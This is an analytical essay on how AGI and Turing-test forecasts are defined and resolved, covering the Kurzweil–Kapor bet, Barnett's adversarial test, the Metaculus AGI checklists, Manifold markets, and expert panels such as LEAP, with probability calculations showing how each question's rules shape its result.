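Suppose the computer is so good that the judges can only guess, and each judge independently puts the four candidates in random order. All four then have the same chance of meeting the ranking condition. At least two of them always meet it, because the candidates with the two highest medians each match or beat two others. A third also meets it if the second- and third-highest medians tie, which happens with probability 2/9. All four meet it if the lowest three medians tie, which happens with probability 1/36. The computer's chance is the expected number of successful candidates divided by four:

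$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{2 + \tfrac{2}{9} + \tfrac{1}{36}}{4} = \frac{9}{16} \approx 56\%$$

If ties counted against the computer, its chance would be 7/16, or 44%. If the judges all agreed on the order, there would be no ties and its chance would be exactly 50%.

The verdict condition makes no difference if each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. A computer that meets the ranking condition can't have come last with two judges, so at least two have labelled it human. But the rules don't limit how many candidates a judge may call machines. For a computer exactly as convincing as the people, the chance of passing falls to 50% if wary judges give that label to their two lowest candidates, and to 16% if they give it to everyone but their top candidate.

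The number of trials matters far more. The table compares the indistinguishable computer with a weaker one that each judge ranks last half the time, twice as often as by chance, and otherwise ranks at random among the other positions. The figures are for independent trials in which judges label only their lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

| What the computer must pass | Indistinguishable computer | Weaker computer |
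|---|---|---|
| A single trial | 56% | 30% |
| All three trials in a session | 18% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 59% | 22% |
| At least one of three | 92% | 66% |
| At least one of nine, over three sessions | 99.9% | 96% |

Read literally, the rules favour Kurzweil, because they define passing by the votes in one trial and he wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. The weaker computer would then almost certainly win him the bet over three sessions. A committee that wanted to avoid this could require two passes out of three, but even a perfect imitation would fail about four sessions in ten. If the same judges and foils took part in every trial, the results would be correlated and extra attempts would help less.

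### Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test

The forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote a stricter-sounding test for a question on Metaculus. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) resolves on the date when someone publishes a credible report that an AI has passed. The question defines each adjective in its title:

- **Long:** the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
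- **Informed:** all the judges and foils have an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and of how it fails.
- **Adversarial:** the judges make a good-faith effort to unmask the AI, and the foils do their best to show that they are human.

The foils are therefore on the judges' side, and because they know how AI fails, they can deliberately do what it can't. This makes the test much harder for the AI than one that uses undergraduates or paid online workers. Read literally, though, "long" would cover a two-hour session in which eight judges each had 15 minutes with the AI, whereas the bet guarantees every judge two hours with each candidate.

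The pass mark is also lower than the bet's. The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the foils. With five foils it needs to beat only one of them in a judge's eyes, so a judge counts against it only by ranking it last. An indistinguishable AI avoids last place among six candidates with probability 5/6. With three judges, it needs two of them:

$$P(\text{pass}) = 3\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right) + \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^3 = \tfrac{25}{27} \approx 93\%$$

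With ten judges the figure is 99.8%. Some of the difference from the bet comes from having more foils, but with the bet's three judges and three foils, Barnett's rule would still give 84%, compared with 56% under the bet's rule.

The drawback is that a fairly detectable AI can also pass. If each expert judge identifies it as the machine half the time, three times the rate expected from guessing among six candidates, it passes 50% of tests with three judges and 62% with ten. Anyone can run a qualifying test, with no limit on attempts, and the question resolves at the first success regardless of earlier failures. Five three-judge tests would give this AI a 97% chance of passing at least once.

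Barnett's rule is still more sensible than the bet's ranking condition for a forecast about human-level imitation. A contestant who is as good as the others should usually pass such a test, but under the ranking condition that contestant has only about an even chance. Fixing the number of attempts in advance could offset the leniency of Barnett's rule.

### Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

The latest available Metaculus figures are from October 2025. The question on the bet by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85%, with 525 forecasters. For the long, informed, adversarial test, 175 forecasters gave a median date of 10 May 2029, with an interquartile range of November 2026 to October 2033. The median had been 10 March 2029 two months earlier, so the forecast had hardly moved.

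A median of May 2029 implies only a little over 50% for a pass before 2030, well short of the 85% for the bet. Barnett's pass mark is easier, so it can't explain the gap. One likely reason is that his test uses expert judges. Another is that the bet's rules provide for a final session in 2029, while nobody has to hold Barnett's test. The two forecasts also come from different groups of people.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, have been less sure that Kurzweil will win. In April 2025, a related Manifold market, *AGI When?*, put the chance of an AI passing the bet's test by the end of 2029 at 58%. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% that July. In November, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two markets on the bet, at 52% and 55%. The larger of the two was at 54% in June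 2026, with 985 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

The terms of the bet could account for much of this 30-point disagreement between the platforms. A forecaster who was certain that indistinguishable machines would exist by 2029, and who expected a single session, should give Kurzweil about a 59% chance of winning if two passes out of three are necessary and about 92% if one is enough. There is no evidence that the forecasters reasoned this way. A machine might also seem more human than the foils, as GPT-4.5 did in short games, which would raise both probabilities.

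The market *AGI When?* supplies the date for a countdown on Manifold's AI page. It resolves to the year when an AI exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". It refers to both the bet and Barnett's question for criteria, and its own criteria are described as a draft. A copy of the market saved in December 2025 shows an expected year of 2032, and one saved in May 2026 shows 2046. The copies seem to be older than their dates, so the forecast may not have moved 14 years in five months.

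In the copy showing 2032, Manifold traders were still wondering how they would react to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and trading volume was well below its April 2025 level. That figure probably dates from autumn 2024. Two copies saved in March 2026 show 2036 and 2038, and both include the same comments from early 2026, which the 2046 copy lacks. The likely sequence is 2032 in autumn 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2034 in May, a spike to 2046 in the following months, and then a fall to 2036–2038.

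The spike was probably a quirk of the market. The headline figure is a mean, and the last option covers 2049 and every later year, so moving ten percentage points from 2029 to that option raises the mean by two years. While the headline figure was 2031, a trader on Manifold added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which puts the median no later than 2029. Another trader had complained earlier that a single player could swing the figure if nobody was ready to trade against them.

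A mean of 2046 is also hard to reconcile with the markets on the bet. If an AI has even a 52% chance of passing by the end of 2029, the mean can't be later than about 2039. None of the comments in the copy from Manifold explains such a jump, so the best guess is that it came from a large trade that others soon reversed.

The slower drift from 2031 towards 2038 may reflect doubts about the test. One trader who sold in early 2026 gave two reasons: somebody has to bother to run the test, and somebody has to supply a leading model that will pass itself off as human. Companies train their models to be honest about being AI and to refuse some requests, so a judge could expose one by asking for something it won't provide. Another trader concluded that, for this reason, Kurzweil should lose under the bet's exact terms however capable the models are. In the formula for P(yes), these are arguments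 that *s* is low, not evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

By late 2026 nobody appears to have run either test. Manifold's traders knew of no test planned before the bet's final session, and the longest fixed-length games in Jones and Bergen's study lasted 15 minutes. The bet could end without a test, because the general rules of Long Bets let the bettors settle it themselves if both are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise, the Long Now Foundation decides.

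### How far the rules replace judgement

The bet's rules fix the length of the interviews, the number of people and the way to count the votes, and anyone who has the judges' labels and rankings will calculate the same result. But a second run of the test might not produce the same labels and rankings, even under the same rules.

If a computer were indistinguishable from a human, it would have a 56% chance of passing a trial, and two trials would give the same verdict only 51% of the time. Requiring two passes out of three trials raises the agreement between two sessions to just 52%. A clumsy chatbot would fail every time, so the rules give a repeatable answer in easy cases. Benchmarks have borderline cases too, but adding questions can reduce their random error. Each trial here requires 24 hours of interviews and yields only three judges' opinions.

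A larger panel would reduce the role of luck, but the committee would still choose the judges. Undergraduates were much harder for LLaMa to fool than online workers were, and two committees acting in good faith could choose judges who differ just as much.

The committee also writes the instructions for every participant, including the computer, though Kurzweil may select the model. This must have seemed a formality in 2002, but a language model's instructions are its prompt, and GPT-4.5's results depended heavily on its prompt.

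Kurzweil and Kapor can change the general rules by agreement while both are available. If either is unavailable, the committee can change the rules if it finds them inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. A bet that runs for 27 years needs some such power, and the balanced committee is a good safeguard against either side abusing it. Still, where the two sides disagree, the outcome may depend largely on the third member.

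Barnett's question specifies even less, since it allows any format and relies on Metaculus administrators to judge whether a test was well designed. It requires judges to understand "contemporary" AI, which protects against the outdated habits that lay judges showed with GPT-5. But this also means the standard changes over time, so a system that passes in 2027 might fail in 2030, once judges have had three years to learn its weaknesses.

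Traders disagree about what a pass would mean. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, Daniel Reeves, who was betting against early AGI, doubted that anything short of true AGI could survive hours of expert questioning. A critic replied that the judges would rely on trick questions that would be useless within two years and that many of the human foils would also fail. This objection is stronger against the bet than against Barnett's test, whose foils know AI well and should recognise the tricks.

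A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about one forecasting group's estimates, suggests that passing a Turing test may not coincide with economic impact, a problem that better judges can't fix. People might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after it has transformed the economy, and an AI that passes might have little economic effect because it costs too much or regulators restrict it.

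## Metaculus's two checklists for general AI

A Turing test covers only conversation. Two Metaculus questions add other tasks and require one AI system to pass them all. More than 1,700 forecasters have answered each question, and news stories quote the median forecasts as dates for AGI.

The weaker question came first. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which such a system would become public. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. The system has to:

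- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve (in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy);
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
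- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be "unified", meaning that the same system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it is doing during the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. Anthony described all the tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, although by definition only a quarter of students reach the 75th percentile.

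The stronger question followed in August 2020. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, kept the unity clause but replaced all four tasks, and required only that "at least some humans" could do each one. A copy of the criteria on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists them:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio (Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test is a separate and later question);
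- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware;
- average at least 90% on the exam questions of MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, where only the system's first answer to each problem counts.

The third item has since become easier. A March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page, saved by Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, no longer includes the 75% minimum for each subject and requires only the 90% average. A model could therefore meet this requirement despite being very weak in one subject. Forecasts from before and after the change share a title and a chart, but they are about slightly different events.

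### Who can declare a result

Both questions can be resolved by a direct demonstration, or by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. Both also provide for a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. The weak question uses this vote only if people dispute whether a system qualifies, while the strong question is resolved by whichever of the three comes first. Read literally, the strong question's rules would let Barnett and one expert resolve it before any robot has assembled a car, though presumably they would have to judge the system against the same four items.

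A developer's statement counts only if it is about these criteria. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition. Even a firmer announcement of AGI wouldn't have been enough. Someone at OpenAI would have to state that the model can explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, or assemble the scale-model Ferrari.

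### Which items current models have met

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, shared a post by Stefan Schubert that credited three models with passing three of the four items on the weak checklist. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the post matched GPT-3 to the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 to the SAT and GPT-4.5 to the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. The question requires a single system to pass all four, but this is a minor objection because a later model can generally do what an earlier one did. The detailed conditions for each item are a bigger problem.

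The Winograd item is the safest of the three because it needs only a score on a suitable set of sentences. For the SAT item, a model's ability to do school mathematics is hardly in doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. But a resolver would also need to know that the model's training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. The enormous amounts of web text that models learn from very likely include more than that, and developers seldom publish what they used. A strict resolver might therefore have to reject a system that plainly has the ability.

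*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for a machine because it gives rewards so rarely that trial and error teaches a player very little. The limit of 100 hours makes the item a test of how fast the system learns. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a test of OpenAI's first computer-use agent on a substitute, a simple platform game adapted so that the agent could see its parts. The agent got stuck on a ladder and finished only after several hints. The blogger concluded that AI now met the original intention of the *Montezuma's Revenge* item, but conceded that the real game's visuals and controls were far beyond this agent. That conclusion is too generous for resolving the question, which requires the actual game. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is better evidence that a 2026 model could learn the game, but that is still only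 an inference.

The two benchmarks on the strong list have been neglected. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of prediction markets from early 2025, gives scores of 88.7% on MMLU for GPT-4o and 22% on APPS for GPT-4, and notes that most of the best models had no result on either. Its author guessed that OpenAI's o3 would pass 50% on APPS. Models have improved enormously since then, and current ones can very probably average 90% on MMLU, but developers now publicize scores on newer tests. The APPS threshold might also be out of reach, because even a perfect programmer can't score 90% if more than a tenth of the interview-level problems have faulty answers or test cases.

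The same author thought robotics was probably the limiting item. It probably still is, although the gap is closing fast. Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic used its general-purpose models to control a four-legged robot. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of the tasks alone, and people working with it took 181 minutes to complete the set. By May 2026 Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them alone in under ten minutes. Assembling a model car from small parts is a different skill, though, and requires something like hands.

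### The Loebner item after the Loebner Prize

The Turing test item in the weak question refers to a defunct contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the 2018 final, which had four judges, four chatbots, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one chatbot and one human for 25 minutes, so each chatbot faced 100 minutes of questioning.

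The post points out that even a perfect chatbot would sometimes lose by bad luck. If four judges each have a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, the chance that at least two of them do so, which is enough for silver, is

$$P(\text{silver}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 - 4\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{11}{16} \approx 69\%$$

If judges caught a chatbot three times out of four, it would still win silver 26% of the time. The word "reliably" in the Metaculus question is presumably meant to rule out such flukes, but the question doesn't specify how many passes would be enough.

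Whether GPT-4.5 has met this item depends on what "of the type" covers. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were students and online workers who had five minutes to question two witnesses. Metaculus administrators have said they interpret the item as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because the judges in old Loebner transcripts gave the chatbots Winograd schemas. On that reading, Schubert's list has two items missing, not one. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* rates the Turing item as the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it.

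Other Metaculus questions that relied on the prize have fared worse. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) attracted five forecasters in September 2021, two years after the last contest. Their median was July 2031, and they gave only a 0.5% chance to a date after 2100. They may have expected somebody to revive the contest, or may not have known it had stopped. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous after 33 days.

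Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was much more popular, with 791 forecasters and a final estimate of 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution. Whether Metaculus has since resolved it, and how, is unclear. A third question, *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), is about how long AGI will then take. It still had a live estimate of 1.3 years in October 2025, but that period begins only when an AI passes the test.

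The weak question avoided the medal question's problem because it specifies a type of test that anybody can hold, but nobody is obliged to hold one. If a system that could pass already exists, and there is a 30% chance each year that somebody organises a proper test, there is about an even chance of waiting two years or more and a 17% chance of waiting more than five. A second item that needs a special event, such as the car assembly in the strong question, makes the wait longer.

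Finding a leading model that will pretend to be human is a bigger obstacle than cost, as with the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. A Loebner final needed only four judges for an afternoon, but one trader on Manifold expected the difficulty of finding a willing model to delay any result by years. A statement by the developers would avoid the need for a test, but few companies would want to announce that their product can pass itself off as a person.

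Both questions resolve to the day when the successful system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judgement comes later. This may partly offset a delay in testing, because a test in 2029 of a model from 2027 could produce a date in 2027. But whoever runs the test will probably choose the newest model, in which case the date will still be late.

### Why the date moved later while models improved

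In early 2020 the median forecast for weakly general AI was about 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median moved sharply earlier around the release of GPT-4. The later figures come from copies of the Metaculus pages.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
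| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The last row comes from a copy of the Metaculus listings saved in late October 2026, though the figures may date from July. The weak question's median is 3 September 2027, and the middle half of its forecasts runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. July is more likely because that range starts before late October. If the figures are from July, then even before Astra came out, the weak forecast had moved almost ten months earlier since June and the strong one more than two years earlier.

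Before that, the weak question's median had been getting later for about three years. It had once been as early as 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. By June 2026 the median was June 2028, more than two and a half years after that earlier date.

Much of this could have happened without anybody becoming more pessimistic about AI. In June 2025, Metaculus forecasters put 25% of their probability before 20 November 2025, 50% before 7 February 2027 and 75% before 4 December 2029. Once 20 November passed without a result, the first 25% no longer applied, and the new median was the old 62.5% point, halfway through the remaining probability. If the probability was spread evenly between the quartiles, that point fell in July 2028. The actual median in February 2026 was five months earlier than that.

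By mid-June 2026 more of the dates in the old forecast had passed, and the same calculation gives a median of March 2029. Metaculus showed 23 June 2028. The date had moved later, but by less than the passing of time alone would imply, so forecasters seem to have come to expect faster progress. The comparison is rough, because forecasts usually give later dates less probability, which would make the calculated medians somewhat earlier, and because many people on the site don't update their forecasts every month.

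For the strong question, by contrast, the Metaculus median in February 2025 was April 2030 and the lower quartile was in October 2026, so only a small part of the probability expired over the following eight months. By the same method, waiting accounts for about half of the median's move to June 2033. The rest must come from forecasters becoming more doubtful, either about AI or about whether anybody would demonstrate these particular tasks.

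*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with what had happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Doubts about the demonstrations that the checklists require have held up better than doubts about AI itself. Better mathematics or coding can't bring either checklist's date forward much if the remaining obstacles are an Atari game, a model car and a contest that nobody organises.

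### Requiring every item

When a checklist requires every item, the question resolves on the date AI meets the last one. Suppose AI meets the Winograd item in 2022, the SAT item in 2023, the Turing item in 2027 and the Atari item in 2029. The question then resolves to 2029, and would do so even if AI had met the other three in 2021. One trader in the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unity clause.

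Uncertainty about when each item will be met pushes the date back further. If each of four items has a 50% chance of being met by the end of 2028, and their dates are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is about 6%. For that chance to be 50%, each item would need a chance of about 84%. In practice the items are related, because a better model helps with several at once. If all four were always met at the same time, the chance of meeting them all by the end of 2028 would be 50%, so the true figure is between 6% and 50%.

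The argument for this strictness is that it excludes narrow systems. When Anthony wrote the weak question, specialised programs already dominated image recognition, speech recognition and translation without being general in any useful sense. A program built for one task might do well on one item, but it would be unlikely to pass the other three, which have little in common with the first.

Multiplying the chances for each item therefore makes a false yes less likely, though it also delays a true one. As in the first section, *s* and *f* are the chances that a question resolves yes by its deadline with and without human-level AI. Suppose that if human-level AI exists, the chance that somebody confirms each item is 95% for the Winograd item, 95% for the SAT, 80% for the Atari game and 50% for the Turing test, which may not take place. Suppose a narrow system has a 30% chance on each. The table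 treats the items as independent and starts from a 50% probability of human-level AI.

| Rule | *s* | *f* | P(H) after a yes | P(H) after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four items | 36% | 0.8% | 98% | 39% |
| Any three of the four | 85% | 8% | 91% | 14% |

When all four items are required, a yes is nearly conclusive, but a no is very weak evidence because the most likely reason for it is that nobody ran the Turing test. Dropping one item makes a yes somewhat less reliable and a no far more informative. On these numbers, the three-item rule looks like the better choice for a forecast with a deadline.

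The protection against narrow systems may also be weaker than the 0.8% figure suggests. A developer could fine-tune one language model on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and the Atari game. The same weights would handle all three and the model could talk about its answers, which is all the unity clause requires, but the model might still be poor at everything else. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar concern about the other list, that a rigid system unable to develop new abilities might satisfy it. The market stood at 76%, but it was tiny, and its resolution depends on its creator's feeling about whether the system deserves to be called AGI.

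The lists can also give too late a date for human-level AI. *Forecasting AGI* argues that an AI might do all the purely intellectual work a person can do before any robot meets the assembly item. Another problem is that all the items are short. The longest single task is 100 hours of a video game, and the longest tasks on the strong list are a two-hour conversation and assembling the car. An AI could pass every item and still be unable to carry a project through several months, which is what many people have in mind when they ask about human-level AI.

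### Whether forecasters read the criteria

The medians can be read as forecasts of when the criteria will be met only if forecasters had those criteria in mind. Commenters discussed this under a forum post by Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. One reader asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft's researchers had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied that the question covered only its specific resolution criteria, not weak AGI itself. David Mathers added that the benchmarks weren't very important in themselves, but that people presumed meeting them would coincide with the changes that mattered.

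Some critics suspect that many forecasters don't read the detailed criteria and instead give a date for AGI as they imagine it. They argue that the median dates are too early for criteria that include a Turing test, because mainstream chatbots refuse some requests, which lets judges identify them. This is weak evidence that forecasters haven't read the criteria, since they may expect someone to build a model that refuses fewer requests.

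The criteria are easy to get wrong. The blogger who tested OpenAI's agent attributed the strong question's two-hour Turing test to the weak one. Blockchain.News reported the 75th percentile on the SAT as 75% accuracy, and The Decoder described a robot assembling a car without mentioning that the car is a scale model.

Another commenter on Leong's post, Vasco Grilo, reported that the community's forecasts on yes/no questions about AI, taken a year before resolution, had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Across all subjects the score was 0.145. The sample included only 13 AI questions. Metaculus's own prediction, which is separate from the community's, scored 0.107 on them, so the forecasts contained useful information.

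A stronger reason for doubt is that the forecasts fit together badly. On the same Metaculus page as the latest medians, 357 forecasters expect superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak question's median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the strong question's median. In October 2025 the same calculation gave July 2030, almost three years before the strong question's median at the time. Medians don't strictly add up, and different people answered each question. But taken at face value, the forecasts put superintelligence before an AI that can pass for human for two hours and assemble a model Ferrari. Either many forecasters weren't thinking about the model Ferrari, or they expected an AI to demonstrate the assembly long after the AI they cared about had arrived.

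## Letting a named expert or a panel decide

Asking an expert whether AGI has arrived is easier than resolving one of Metaculus's checklists, which can stall because nobody runs the tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used both methods in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasters gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. They also forecast when a single AI system would meet a four-item checklist.

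### Bostrom or a checklist

The checklist combined parts of Metaculus's two. The system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems from APPS, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The tournament lasted four months and had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts. They worked in teams and could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI questions with FRI, gives these medians:

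| | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| Number who answered | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| AI meets the checklist | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for the checklist | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Number who answered | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |

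Drawing a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 forecasts gives a rough date when each group's probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI reaches 50%. For superforecasters that date is about 2077, 17 years after their checklist date. For experts it is about 2056, ten years after theirs. The forecasts for the two questions are close for the next decade or so and then diverge. Experts gave a 95% chance that an AI would meet the checklist by 2097, but only an 85% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100.

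The delay may mean that forecasters thought an AI could meet the checklist without being AGI, or that they expected Bostrom to be slow to recognise AGI. One team's write-up listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as a possible obstacle, alongside existential catastrophes and slow scientific progress. Another team borrowed Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation and suggested that whatever runs it might want to prevent full AI.

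The samples are too small to support further conclusions. The domain experts' 9% for 2030 is the median of five answers, so it is one person's estimate. Far more experts answered the checklist question than the Bostrom question, and part of the ten-year gap could come from differences in who chose to answer each question.

After the tournament, FRI sent the participants a survey with another definition of AGI: cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and the median expert 25%. Drawing straight lines between the forecasts on the Bostrom question gives about 42% and 61% for the same year. Some of that difference may come from the method, because the survey had more respondents (78 superforecasters and 59 experts), who weren't rewarded for accuracy and couldn't confer. ChatGPT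 came out while the survey was running, which, if anything, should have raised the answers.

The survey also suggests that a label can affect forecasts even when the event is defined numerically. It defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak, and the experts' median probability for this by 2070 was 16%. When a separate question asked about the same growth by 2100 without using the label, their median was 10%, although a later deadline can't make an event less likely. The label could presumably affect a judge's decision too.

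### Relying on one person

Bostrom was born in 1973, so he would be 77 in 2050 and 127 in 2100, older than anybody is known to have lived. The superforecasters put 54 percentage points of their probability between those two dates. If he lives to 90, a straight line between their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 reaches only about 35% by the year he dies. The forecasters must have assumed that somebody would replace him as judge, expected people to live much longer, or, most likely, treated his name as shorthand for whether AGI exists. The rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet provide for a replacement who represents the absent man's views, but somebody still has to choose the replacement.

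A judge can change his mind about what counts as human-level AI even though the wording of the question stays the same. If a single yes settles the question, a judge who says yes in 2031 and retracts it in 2032 has still settled it in 2031, so wavering makes an early yes more likely. An early yes becomes less likely if the judge's standards rise with each new model.

A named judge is also an obvious target for lobbying. The stakes in a research tournament are low, but if a contract or a large market depended on Bostrom's opinion, companies would have a reason to fund his work or show him private demonstrations. A private demonstration might be the best evidence available, which makes it hard to write a rule against lobbying. Bostrom could also speak early or hold back for motives of his own, since his declaration that AGI exists would make headlines and might influence regulation.

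The outcome also depends on who is named. A question that named Greg Brockman would have resolved yes in September 2026, when he said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but one that named a committed sceptic might stay open for decades even if the models were the same.

### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019 the forecasters Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber tried to set up a standing panel, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, to settle questions for any forecasting project that asked. They wanted at least five members at first and perhaps 20 or more later. All would have at least a PhD student's knowledge of AI, and they would come from different organisations and branches of the field. Members would meet about once a quarter and decide yes/no questions by majority vote. They had to sign a public pledge to answer by a date fixed in advance, but they didn't have to give reasons.

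The council was meant for questions that a strict test can't settle. Suppose that in 2000 somebody forecast that by 2020 a program would learn to play Othello at a superhuman level purely by playing against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go that way, could very probably have done it, but under a strict test the forecast would be wrong if nobody had built the Othello program. The council could instead rule on whether an attempt with the technology of 2020 would have succeeded. It could also compare results when researchers moved from one benchmark to another, decide what a disputed term meant, or judge how plausible a research programme looked.

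Letting a council decide would solve the problem that holds up Metaculus's checklists. Nobody would have to run *Montezuma's Revenge* to test a current model, because the council could decide whether the model would explore all 24 rooms. But the council would be giving an opinion about the test instead of a result, and people who haven't seen a result can disagree about what it would be.

Some of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council's safeguards were sensible. In its request form, the council asked for the exact wording that members would vote on, and required that forecasters know it too. The organisers planned to publish the verdicts as precedents, which would have made changes in standards easier to notice. They also suggested drawing the voters for each question at random once there were enough members, which would have made lobbying harder.

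But five people is a small panel. Suppose 60% of AI researchers would answer yes to a question. Two researchers picked at random would give the same answer 52% of the time. Two panels of five would reach the same majority verdict only 57% of the time, while two panels of 300 would almost always agree.

There is little evidence that the council continued after its trial round, which was supposed to last about a year. A long list of AI forecasting questions from 2023 left many of them for "a resolution council" to settle, with the caveat that this would work only if one could be found that was willing to make the effort. The time required may have been part of the problem, since the council's organisers expected each batch of questions to take a member five to nine hours, for a symbolic payment.

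### LEAP's vote on AGI

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger and pays better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. An expert who answers every survey earns $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations.

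In spring 2026 FRI asked these people how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. It also asked them when this would happen, if it happened at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
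- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of such a vote before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the vote never happens, so it isn't the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Multiplying the two medians gives a 40% chance of a vote by 2050, and the overall probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2058. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same people. All these dates are for a majority opinion, which could form years after the system goes on sale.

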